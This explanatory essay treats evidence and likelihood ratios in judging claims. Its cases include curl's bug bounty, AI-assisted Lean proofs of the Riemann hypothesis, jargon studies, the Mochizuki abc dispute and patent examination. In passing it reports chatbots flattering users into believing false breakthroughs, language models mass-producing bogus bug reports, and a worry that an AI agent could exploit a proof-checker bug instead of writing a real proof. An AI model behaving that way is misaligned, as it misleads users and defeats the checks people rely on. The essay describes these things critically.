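| 4,000 | 10 | rejects 90% of false, 20% of true | 50 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 10 | rejects 99% of false, 50% of true | 45 | 5 |

Passing a filter is evidence that a report is true, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. A true report is eight times as likely as a false one to pass the milder filter, and 50 times as likely to pass the stricter one. At 400 reports a month, the milder filter loses two true reports and is worth using. At 4,000 it is no longer enough, and the team has to discard half of the true reports to find the rest. If the filter selects for credentials, most of the discarded discoveries will have come from people without them. A filter also becomes less useful when people making false claims learn to pass it, for example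 by using language models to write fluent technical prose.

The same arithmetic explains why so many reports arrive. A person gains by sending a report if the chance of a reward, times its size, exceeds the cost of writing it. A 1% chance of $500 is worth $5, which is too little for an afternoon's work but more than enough for a minute with a chatbot.

### The curl bug bounty

The maintainers of curl, a free program and code library that billions of devices contain for transferring data over the internet, had a similar problem. In April 2019 the project started paying people who reported security flaws, through HackerOne, a company that runs such "bug bounties". Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, stopped the payments at the end of January 2026 and gave his reasons in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). By his count, the programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities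 and paid out over $100,000, though press accounts give different totals. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

In a July 2025 post called *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg had written that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour, and sometimes for up to three hours. That adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. When 15% of reports were valid, the team spent about 10 to 80 hours for each real vulnerability, and at 5% it spent 30 to 240. A chatbot can write a false report in about a minute, so refuting one took longer than producing it by far more than Brandolini's factor of ten.

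Stenberg tried several remedies before he ended the bounties. From May 2025 he made reporters state whether they had used AI, and he banned those who sent in rubbish. The project threatened to "ban you and ridicule you in public" if you wasted its time, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. None of this stopped the reports. He told the Swedish trade site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the team had to "brake the flood in order not to drown". In a notice that appears in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems in bad faith. The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, but Stenberg soon called that a mistake. In *curl security moves again* (2026) he announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without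 rewards.

curl stopped paying for bug reports, which reduced the incentive to submit them. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have been the obvious filter, but a crude one, because it would also have blocked useful reports. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, even though most AI-written ones were nonsense. Without the payments, anyone who found a real flaw and wanted it fixed could still report it, though people who hunt for flaws for a living had less reason to look.

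From the spring of 2026 the reports changed again, and many of the AI-assisted ones were good. Stenberg wrote in May that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had offered its latest model to open-source projects. The curl team checked one list of five findings and found one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. Five findings are too few to show much, but one in five is no worse than the 15% of reports that were valid before the flood. The share of valid reports therefore depends on the senders' tools as well as their motives, and a filter tuned to the reports of 2025 would have been wrong a year later. Better reports don't necessarily reduce the team's work, because somebody has to fix every real flaw.

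### Hard to find, easy to check

Some claims take far more work to produce than to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a great deal of computing, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Similarly, a sudoku is usually harder to solve than to check. The source's honesty and competence hardly matter for such claims, because the evidence comes with the claim and is easy to check.

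In October 2026 Anthropic announced the answer to an old puzzle about ECDSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages. ECDSA uses mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and the US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended ones in 2000. Each prime-field curve in the set comes from a "seed", an arbitrary 20-byte number that a standard procedure turns into one of the curve's parameters. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that it had chosen them to plant a secret weakness. The best available story was that NSA employee Jerry Solinas had made them from a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could remember the exact wording.

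Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke phrase, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the computer's clock time. The NSA's program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tested whether they gave a valid curve, and moved on if they did not.

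Anyone can check this claim on a laptop. If drand48 is started with the number 871696354, which represents 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd group of 20 bytes is the published seed of P-256, one of the recommended curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the algorithm to check it. His article *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) lists the starting times for all five prime-field curves, which run from May 1997 to April 1998.

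A coincidence is practically impossible. drand48 has 2⁴⁸ possible internal states, and its state determines everything it produces next, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible groups of 20 bytes. The chance that a seed made in some unrelated way would appear anywhere in the generator's output is therefore at most 1 in 2¹¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10³³, and the same explanation fits five seeds. Hidden faults hardly limit confidence in this result, because Valsorda's separate program would have exposed a mistake in Anthropic's.

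Even so, the check shows only where the seeds came from. Roughly twice as many seeds passed the known tests as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why it skipped the others. He used a separate calculation to assess whether someone could have planted a weakness. If the NSA had been free to choose any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 candidates, it would have had about 2³⁰ options. The one published technique for exploiting the choice of seed needed about 2⁷⁰, so the calculation rules out that technique and, with it, the best-developed version of the suspicion.

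### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Few specialists will therefore spend months on a stranger's manuscript.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude. Instead of a conventional paper, he released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A person reading one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 23 years to read it all.

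The Riemann Hypothesis had been open for 167 years, but confirming that its Lean proof was sound took about a day. Computers checked the proof within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by the afternoon of the first day. One independently written checker got through the full proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, Lean's users and developers certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026).

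Alpöge's reputation might have persuaded people to run the checks, but once the checks had passed, the same files from an anonymous author would have been just as credible.

### What a proof assistant leaves for people to check

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement matches the headline. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it allows a, b and c to be zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

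That slip is harmless in one way, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a typing error turns a theorem into a statement about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 4. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. The headline will be wrong even though every step of the proof is valid.

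Reading the statement can be quick or very slow. It was quick for the Riemann hypothesis, which already had a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, that experts had gone over before anybody had a proof. Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis covering related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, for which he had to write the statements himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the twenty-odd lines clause by clause and shows, for example, that some clauses must say "greater than" rather than "greater than or equal to", because some of these functions have zeros exactly on the boundary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also explains why the formal theorems match the usual ones.

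Other statements depend on much more code. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

A paper described as "checked in Lean" may have Lean code that doesn't state its main theorem, so a reader still needs to find out which theorem was checked. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean files attached. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary. OpenAI had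 never said otherwise.

Xena lists further questions about whether the code compiles, whether it proves the intended statement and whether the proof is valid. Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people reported that the code for the Riemann proof compiled.

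A long program could also contain its conclusion as an unproved assumption, or change the meaning of a term without readers noticing. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, guards against both. Someone other than the claimant writes a short file stating the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. The tool then checks whether the claimant's code proves exactly that theorem using only permitted basic assumptions. For the Riemann proof, the Lean community wrote such a file using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed the match.

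The checker itself may contain a mistake. Lean relies on a small component, the kernel, to approve every step of a proof, and its developers learned in 2026 that AI models are very good at finding bugs there. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls the worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although he had not seen one try unless asked. One defence is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that a bug could still hide in the software that runs the checker. Breitner therefore had AI translate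 the checker into a second language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Riemann proof passed both versions, Lean's official kernel and several other checkers.

None of this explains why the theorem is true, and mathematicians were certain of the result well before they understood it. Two days after the release, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had a 265-page draft guide to the argument for human readers. It reduced the hypothesis to 13 statements whose proofs he had not yet written out in ordinary mathematical language.

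### Showing a result without asking for trust

Most claims cannot go into a proof assistant, but a claimant can sometimes arrange matters so that nobody has to take his word.

A claimant can prove that he knew something by a certain date, without revealing it yet, by publishing a sealed prediction. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published a jumble of letters, *ceiiinosssttuv*, and two years later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence stating that a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it. Nobody could read the law in the jumble, but it proved that he had known it in 1676. Today a claimant can use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. He publishes the string, and when he later reveals the text, anyone can recompute the string and see that he hasn't changed a word. Adding some random characters to the text before hashing it keeps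 anyone from guessing the prediction and confirming it by hashing the guess.

A sealed prediction is not evidence if the predictor sealed many and opened only the right one. Ten tosses of a coin can come out in 1,024 ways, so someone who seals a prediction for each is certain to have a perfect one to show. He therefore has to announce beforehand how many he has sealed. If the inventor of the wire seals his recipe instead of a prediction, he can later prove when he had it, but sealing it doesn't show that it works.

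Public challenge problems prevent claimants from choosing their own test. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number and offered $100 to anyone who could factor it and so decode a secret message. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994, and readers could check their answer with one multiplication. Valsorda's bounty was a similar challenge, and so is the Lean AI formalization leaderboard, where people and AI systems submit proofs of set problems. A solution counts there if it is correct and passes the comparator's tests, regardless of who sent it or how tidy the code is.

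A challenge can let someone prove that he has a method without revealing it. In 1535 the Italian mathematicians Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, which required solving cubic equations, and kept his method secret for years.

Computer scientists made this idea exact in the 1980s with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without telling him anything else. In a standard example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be 1 in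 1,048,576. Twenty correct answers therefore give a likelihood ratio of about a million in favour of the balls being different, and he still doesn't know which one is red. A hidden fault in the test would weaken this evidence, and her answers would prove nothing if a mirror behind him let her see the swaps.

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption is possible, any statement with a proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof. So a mathematician could, in principle, convince others that she has a valid Lean proof of a theorem without showing any of it.

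No such protocol can check a physical fact directly, because somebody has to connect the object to the computation. A secretive inventor can instead simply bring his wire to a laboratory the sceptics choose, let them measure its resistance with their own instruments, and take it home without telling them what it is made of.

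## What does dense jargon tell a reader who cannot follow it?

Most claims reach the public as text, long before anyone brings a sample to a laboratory. The inventor's paper on his wire is full of specialist terms, and readers who cannot follow it tend to take the difficulty as a sign of either expertise or bluff. Neither reaction is justified unless sound papers and empty ones differ in how hard they are to read.

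### What technical language is for

Technical terms save space and prevent misunderstanding. For example, *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) states the abc conjecture, a famous claim about sums of whole numbers, in one sentence: for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples of coprime positive integers a, b and c satisfy both a + b = c and c > d^(1+ε), where d is the product of the distinct prime factors of abc.

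The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c in which the numbers are coprime, meaning they share no factor except 1. The number d is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 3 + 5 = 8, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, which is much larger than 8. In 1 + 8 = 9, they are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is smaller than 9. The conjecture implies that sums like the second are rare. For any fixed power above 1, only finitely many sums have a c larger than d raised to that power. Anyone given these definitions can understand this much in ten minutes with a pencil.

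A reader who cannot follow dense jargon cannot tell whether it makes an exact claim or none at all. Suppose the inventor writes that his wire's "phase coherence index exceeds unity under resonant conditions". Nobody can work out what this means, because neither he nor any textbook defines the index. To a stranger, though, it looks like the same kind of sentence as the abc conjecture, which has an exact meaning.

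### Difficulty as a likelihood ratio

Dense jargon helps lay readers judge a paper only if sound papers and empty ones differ in how often they are impenetrable. If lay readers find 95% of sound physics papers impenetrable and 90% of empty ones, the likelihood ratio of "I cannot follow this" is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. That barely changes the odds that a paper is sound.

The ratio depends on the kind of text. Sound companies usually write plainly for investors because they want them to invest. If 20% of sound prospectuses and 50% of empty ones are full of undefined terms, the ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, and the jargon counts against the claim.

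How strongly confusion counts against a paper also depends on who is confused. A specialist in the paper's subfield might find only 2% of sound papers impenetrable after a serious attempt, but 40% of empty ones. Her failure to follow a paper would then be 20 times as likely if it were empty as if it were sound, which is strong evidence against it. A lay reader's own confusion is much weaker evidence than a report that people in the field are confused too.

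### The nonsense equation

Many people take difficulty as a sign of quality. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately nonsensical article in the journal *Social Text*, but a single hoax shows only that this can happen. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tried to measure this tendency. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics.

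Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree (88% a master's, 12% a doctorate). Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one on food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. For each reader, one abstract chosen at random ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation as "a mathematical model" of "sequential effects". He had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

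He subtracted each reader's rating of the abstract without the equation from their rating of the one with it. The table gives the average difference by field. The last column shows the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well (a 95% confidence interval), calculated from his averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
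|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson concluded that the effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The data support this fairly well for mathematics, science and technology, but they provide little evidence about medicine, because 16 readers are too few to distinguish no effect from one as large as that in the humanities. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

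The average gain was under 5 points on a 100-point scale, while individual differences had a standard deviation of 21, so the equation changed opinions only slightly. Commenters on Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames* also pointed out that participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work and may not have thought hard. Participants saw only abstracts, which often promise something that the paper explains later, so a charitable reader could assume that the model made sense in context. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the post, took the study to show only that irrelevant mathematics sometimes impresses people who don't understand it, not that the effect matters much in public life.

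That modest reading also fits a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, which Eriksson cites. They gave people explanations of psychological phenomena, some with irrelevant neuroscience added. Non-experts found the padded explanations more satisfying, while neuroscience experts found them no better or even worse. Liberman adds that a college course in the subject did not prevent people from being swayed. Weisberg's study used different material and so does not replicate Eriksson's, but both found that the padding impressed only people without the relevant training. Neither study tested why, and Eriksson points out that his scientists may have differed from the other participants in more than mathematical training.

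### When fluent prose became cheap

Dense jargon once gave a little evidence of competence, because it took years to learn. A reader at Language Log quotes Bertrand Russell's joke that young professors should write their first work in a jargon that only a few could understand, after which they could write plain English for the rest of their lives. People can now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to produce jargon without years of study.

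Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect machine help, the team had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, when few people had a chatbot. They then measured how closely the word use in later abstracts matched the human originals and the machine rewrites. They counted an author as a user of language models from that author's first paper to cross a threshold.

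After adopting the models, users posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted them. The increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv, among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3% on bioRxiv, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This difference suggests that help with English explains a good part of the gain. The models may not have caused all of it, because an author in a productive spell posts more papers, which gives the detector more chances to find signs of model use.

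Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of papers' writing, which bears on jargon. They used the Flesch formula, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of machine help, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs.

An invented example shows the effect of such a reversal. Suppose that among human-written papers, 60% of good ones and 50% of weak ones use complex language, so complexity has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in a paper's favour. Among machine-assisted papers, 70% of good ones and 80% of weak ones use it, which gives a ratio of about 0.88. If half of the good papers and half of the weak ones are machine-assisted, then 65% of each use complex language. The ratio is then exactly 1, so a reader who cannot tell which papers had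 machine help learns nothing about a paper's quality from its complexity.

However, Kusumegi and colleagues judged quality by whether a preprint had been published by June 2024, not by whether it was right. They considered only preprints posted from 2023 onwards, so a sound paper posted in spring 2024 might still have been under review, though the pattern held when they controlled for month and field. They also found the reversal in 28,000 referee reports on all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. Referees' scores are a better measure than publication, but they are still opinions. If referees dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot's, they may mark down good work for its style.

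The detector has a similar bias. It checks only abstracts and misses machine text that has been heavily edited, so careless authors are probably over-represented among the papers it catches. The Flesch formula is also a poor measure of jargon, since "spin" and "ring" are technical terms with one syllable each, while the ordinary word "unfortunately" has five. The study is good evidence that polished writing no longer indicates quality in research papers, at least as referees judge quality. It is weaker evidence that complicated machine-assisted papers are usually bad, and it covers models much less capable than those of late 2026.

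### Discoveries made with a chatbot

Some people without training in a field come to believe, while talking to a chatbot, that they have made a breakthrough in it. The chatbot uses the field's vocabulary, connects ideas from several disciplines, and tends to agree with the user. After weeks of this, the user has a long, fluent document and a chatbot that sounds expert and agrees with it. He may be sincere and still be no better able than his readers to tell whether the text means anything.

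A chatbot's praise for a claim it helped develop is not independent evidence, so it calls for caution. The chatbot's involvement is not itself a reason to dismiss the claim, since Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The user can easily get a second opinion by giving the document to a different model, with its memory of earlier conversations turned off, and presenting it as somebody else's work. He should decide how much weight to give the answer before he sees it. He should not take a bad verdict back to the first chatbot, which may well talk him out of accepting it.

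Asking an AI model to judge a technical text is a weaker check than it looks, because the answer depends on the model and the question. In 2025 one person asked a model to compare a long, mostly machine-written essay with several well-known ones, and the model ranked it first. When asked to filter out spam from cranks, a model classified the same essay as the work of a crank. The check will catch gross errors, such as a formula that adds a quantity of meaning to a number of seconds, but a model's praise is little evidence that a text is sound.

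A stronger test is for the user to state a specific hypothesis, publish its predictions in advance, and then run the experiment. That is good advice for most people who think they have overturned physics, but it is too narrow as a definition of science. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution first gained acceptance by explaining what naturalists had already seen. A simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one can also be a real advance. "There are twenty people in this room" is new, testable and precise, but no scientist would care. So the experiment can show that an idea is right without showing that it matters, and a few good ideas will fail the test because there is no experiment to run.

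Experts can be fooled too. Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes a paper in the journal *Physics Letters B* based on original work by OpenAI's GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took some time to realise it was wrong, and he warned of "papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct". When one commenter on Woit's blog thought it harsh to call the paper nonsense, another replied that the word was accurate because the paper set out to show one thing but used criteria for another. Such a mistake is hard to see because each equation can be correct by itself.

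### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

In all these cases, someone with the right training could eventually see what was wrong. The case of Shinichi Mochizuki, an established mathematician at Kyoto University, is harder because specialists could not agree on what they were reading. In August 2012 he released four papers on what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) and announced that they implied the abc conjecture.

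Project LANA (2026), a group that set out to check Mochizuki's theory by computer, reports that his papers were long, used a great deal of new terminology and depended on a vast body of his earlier work. It adds that his colleagues organised seminars and international workshops, where supporters warned newcomers not to rely on their existing intuitions, and that many outside experts could not tell which points they would have to check. O'Neil had already argued in November 2012 that it was Mochizuki's job to convince other mathematicians, not theirs to decipher him.

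In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two specialists in neighbouring fields, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They became convinced that it failed at the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. The argument uses several copies of the real number line. Scholze and Stix found that matching them up consistently introduced a factor so large that the final inequality could not prove anything like abc. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified by treating objects as identical when his theory must keep them distinct.

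The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020, after a long refereeing process, and published them in 2021. Publication would be strong evidence for an ordinary theorem, but it persuaded few people here because the published version did not resolve the objection to Corollary 3.12. Woit's *ABC is Still a Conjecture* argues that Scholze and Stix had shown that the argument was flawed, and that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still believed it.

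Other mathematicians tried to rebuild the theory in their own terms. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that a theory of this kind does exist, but for a deeper reason than Mochizuki gave. He identifies a gap in an earlier theorem that Mochizuki relied on. The theorem does not provide a way to exhibit the many distinct structures that the later papers need. Joshi's restatement has its own critics, and because it adds a new foundation, it hardly confirms the original.

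Project LANA brought the dispute closest to a precise question. Its core members include Hoshi, who works with Mochizuki, and the Lean experts Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. They planned to translate the disputed passage into Lean, where every step must be explicit. Their interim report of July 2026 describes the passage roughly as follows. Mochizuki calculates one quantity directly and also puts it through a long procedure that gives a range of possible results with a known upper limit. If the direct value is among those results, it cannot exceed the limit, and the abc conjecture follows. LANA could not find or reconstruct a proof that the direct value is among them.

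In their report, LANA's members accept the calculation in Scholze and Stix's 2018 objection but think that Mochizuki's argument need not use the comparison that produces the fatal factor. They call the compatibility he does need "not manifestly false". They therefore gave no verdict on the theory. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), they had not yet decided whether the gap was in the mathematics or in their own understanding.

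Mochizuki also took up Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents skeletal code for the disputed step and treats Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification. Mochizuki's group built on an outline by Topaz. LANA welcomed the exchange but found that the code still assumed many parts without proof.

On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had also proved the abc conjecture with Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he had so far released only Lean statements of the results, with placeholders where the proofs would go, so nobody could check the proofs yet. His record made the announcement far more credible than a stranger's would have been, and the mathematician Daniel Litt expected the proofs shortly. Even a complete proof would not show that Mochizuki's is valid, since a faulty argument can have a true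 conclusion.

In 2012, outsiders could infer little from the density of Mochizuki's papers, because new theories are often hard and he had a good reputation. Fourteen years later, people with the right training, including one of his own collaborators, still could not reconstruct the crucial step after years of patient work. Even a reader who cannot follow the mathematics can take that as strong evidence that the published proof is incomplete, though it is much weaker evidence that nobody could ever complete it.

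### Questions to put to an opaque text

A lay reader cannot repeat LANA's work but can ask simpler questions of the same kind. These questions are more useful for exposing empty texts than for confirming sound ones. If 95% of sound papers and 30% of empty ones pass a given test, passing multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by about 3, while failing divides them by 14.

The reader can begin by checking whether the text defines its terms, then replace each term with its definition and see whether the sentence still makes a claim. Eriksson's extra sentence fails this test because its symbols refer to nothing in the abstract. Professional work can fail too. Mochizuki's argument relies on certain objects being "linked", and LANA points out that if this means only that an isomorphism, or structural match, exists between them, then it is true of any two such objects and adds no information.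 The test does not catch false claims whose terms are properly defined, such as the LK-99 team's.

Units are easy to check with school physics. If the inventor adds his wire's temperature to its resistance, the sum means nothing, because kelvins and ohms measure different things. Both sides of an equation must also have the same units. E = mc² passes, since a mass times a speed squared is an energy, and E = mc³ fails. But the check misses wrong numerical factors, so E = 2mc² also passes. It misses wrong signs too, and Xena notes that a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers. Sound papers sometimes seem to fail because physicists often set the speed of light equal to 1 and leave it out, so it is fair to ask the author to put it back.

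A theory meant to replace an accepted one should predict a number that differs from the old theory's. Einstein's general relativity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc, about twice what a calculation from Newton's physics gave, and astronomers could measure the difference. A theory that is "consistent with all known observations" may have been built to fit them. An author can pass this test with a precise number that is wrong or that nobody can measure for decades, or with a formula that has enough adjustable constants to match any measurement. The reader should ask whether the author fixed the number before anyone measured it.

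It also helps to ask whether a specialist with no connection to the author can restate the argument in her own words, and whether the author accepts her version. Mochizuki's proof has had trouble with this test since 2012, and he rejected Scholze and Stix's restatement outright. False claims pass easily if they are clear. Within days of the LK-99 announcement, physicists could explain what the Korean team had said. An author can also pay a consultant for a friendly summary, or get one from a chatbot, which will smoothly summarise almost any text, even a meaningless one. It is harder to fake the result if the specialist has to derive a consequence that the author did not mention.

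Finally, the reader can ask the author what result would make him give up the claim. The inventor might answer that he would withdraw it if an independent laboratory measured ordinary resistance in a wire he had supplied. If he cannot name any such result, the text gives others nothing to test. A dishonest author can still name an experiment too expensive for anyone to run, or name a cheap one and make excuses afterwards. An offer to be refuted can settle nothing if the parties disagree about what counts as a refutation. In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in IUT, although Scholze and Stix had said for five years that they had found one.

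## What does a patent prove about whether an invention works?

The inventor of the wire can also point to his patent, which sounds more official than a paper full of specialist terms. A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, and in the United States it normally expires 20 years after the filing date. In return, the inventor publishes a description that others can learn from. An inventor can get a patent without anyone having seen the invention work.

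In 2005 a team led by the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported in *Science* that it had cloned human embryos. The data were fake and the journal retracted the paper, but Hwang received a US patent on the technique in February 2014. The stem-cell scientist Jeanne Loring told the *New York Times* that her first reaction was "You can't patent something that doesn't exist." Freilich's *Prophetic Patents* (2019) calls that reaction sensible but wrong.

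### What an examiner checks

A US patent application ends with numbered claims, which define what the owner could stop others from doing. The rest, called the specification, describes the invention. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) asks whether the claimed invention is new and useful, whether it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and whether the specification teaches such a person to make and use it.

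The novelty and obviousness tests compare an invention with earlier patents and publications, so passing them is hardly evidence that it works. A physically impossible machine may well be new. The usefulness, or "utility", requirement is more relevant because it includes operability, meaning that the invention must be able to do what the applicant claims.

Under the USPTO's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* (2013), however, an examiner must start by presuming that the applicant's statements about utility are true. To reject the application as inoperable, the examiner has to show that a skilled person would more likely than not doubt those statements, citing documents where possible and otherwise explaining the science. The applicant has to respond only after the examiner has shown this, and can do so with arguments, test results, expert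 declarations or narrower claims. If the examiner finds no reason for doubt and no other defect, the applicant is entitled to the patent. A granted patent may therefore mean only that the patent office found no reason to object.

An invention also needs to do very little to pass the utility test. One court held that a device fails only if it is "totally incapable of achieving a useful result", and crude or partial success is enough. An applicant who names several uses needs only one credible one. The USPTO tells examiners not to make applicants delete inessential statements about utility, whether or not they are accurate. If the inventor's claims cover any wire of a certain composition, and he lists carrying ordinary current among its uses, the wire passes even if it never superconducts, and his paragraphs about transforming the power grid can stay in the application.

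Examiners may ask for more evidence when a skilled person would think an invention unlikely to work, but the USPTO wants them to do so rarely. The office does not ordinarily require a model except in cases of perpetual motion. If an examiner questions whether any other device works, the applicant must show that it does but may choose how. For a new material, the office may also ask for a specimen, so an examiner could ask the inventor of a new wire for a piece of it, though no rule requires the examiner to ask.

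Courts have upheld rejections of a cold-fusion process, a method of improving the taste of food with a magnetic field, a flying machine that was supposed to work by flapping, and uncharacterised mixtures for curing a wide range of cancers. USPTO describes such cases as rare and warns examiners not to label an invention "incredible" before assessing it.

### Patents on things nobody has built

A patent application must teach a skilled person how to make and use the invention without unreasonable experimentation, a requirement called enablement. USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement* (2013), since updated, lists eight factors for judging this, including the breadth of the claims, the predictability of the field, the amount of guidance and the existence of working examples. An examiner must weigh the factors together and may not reject an application for lack of enablement solely because it contains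 no evidence that the invention works.

There is a good reason patents don't require a finished device. When the physicist Gordon Gould applied for a patent on a light amplifier, the key component of a laser, nobody had built one. A court later held that this was not enough to reject his application. Lasers did work, so such a requirement would have shut out an inventor who was right.

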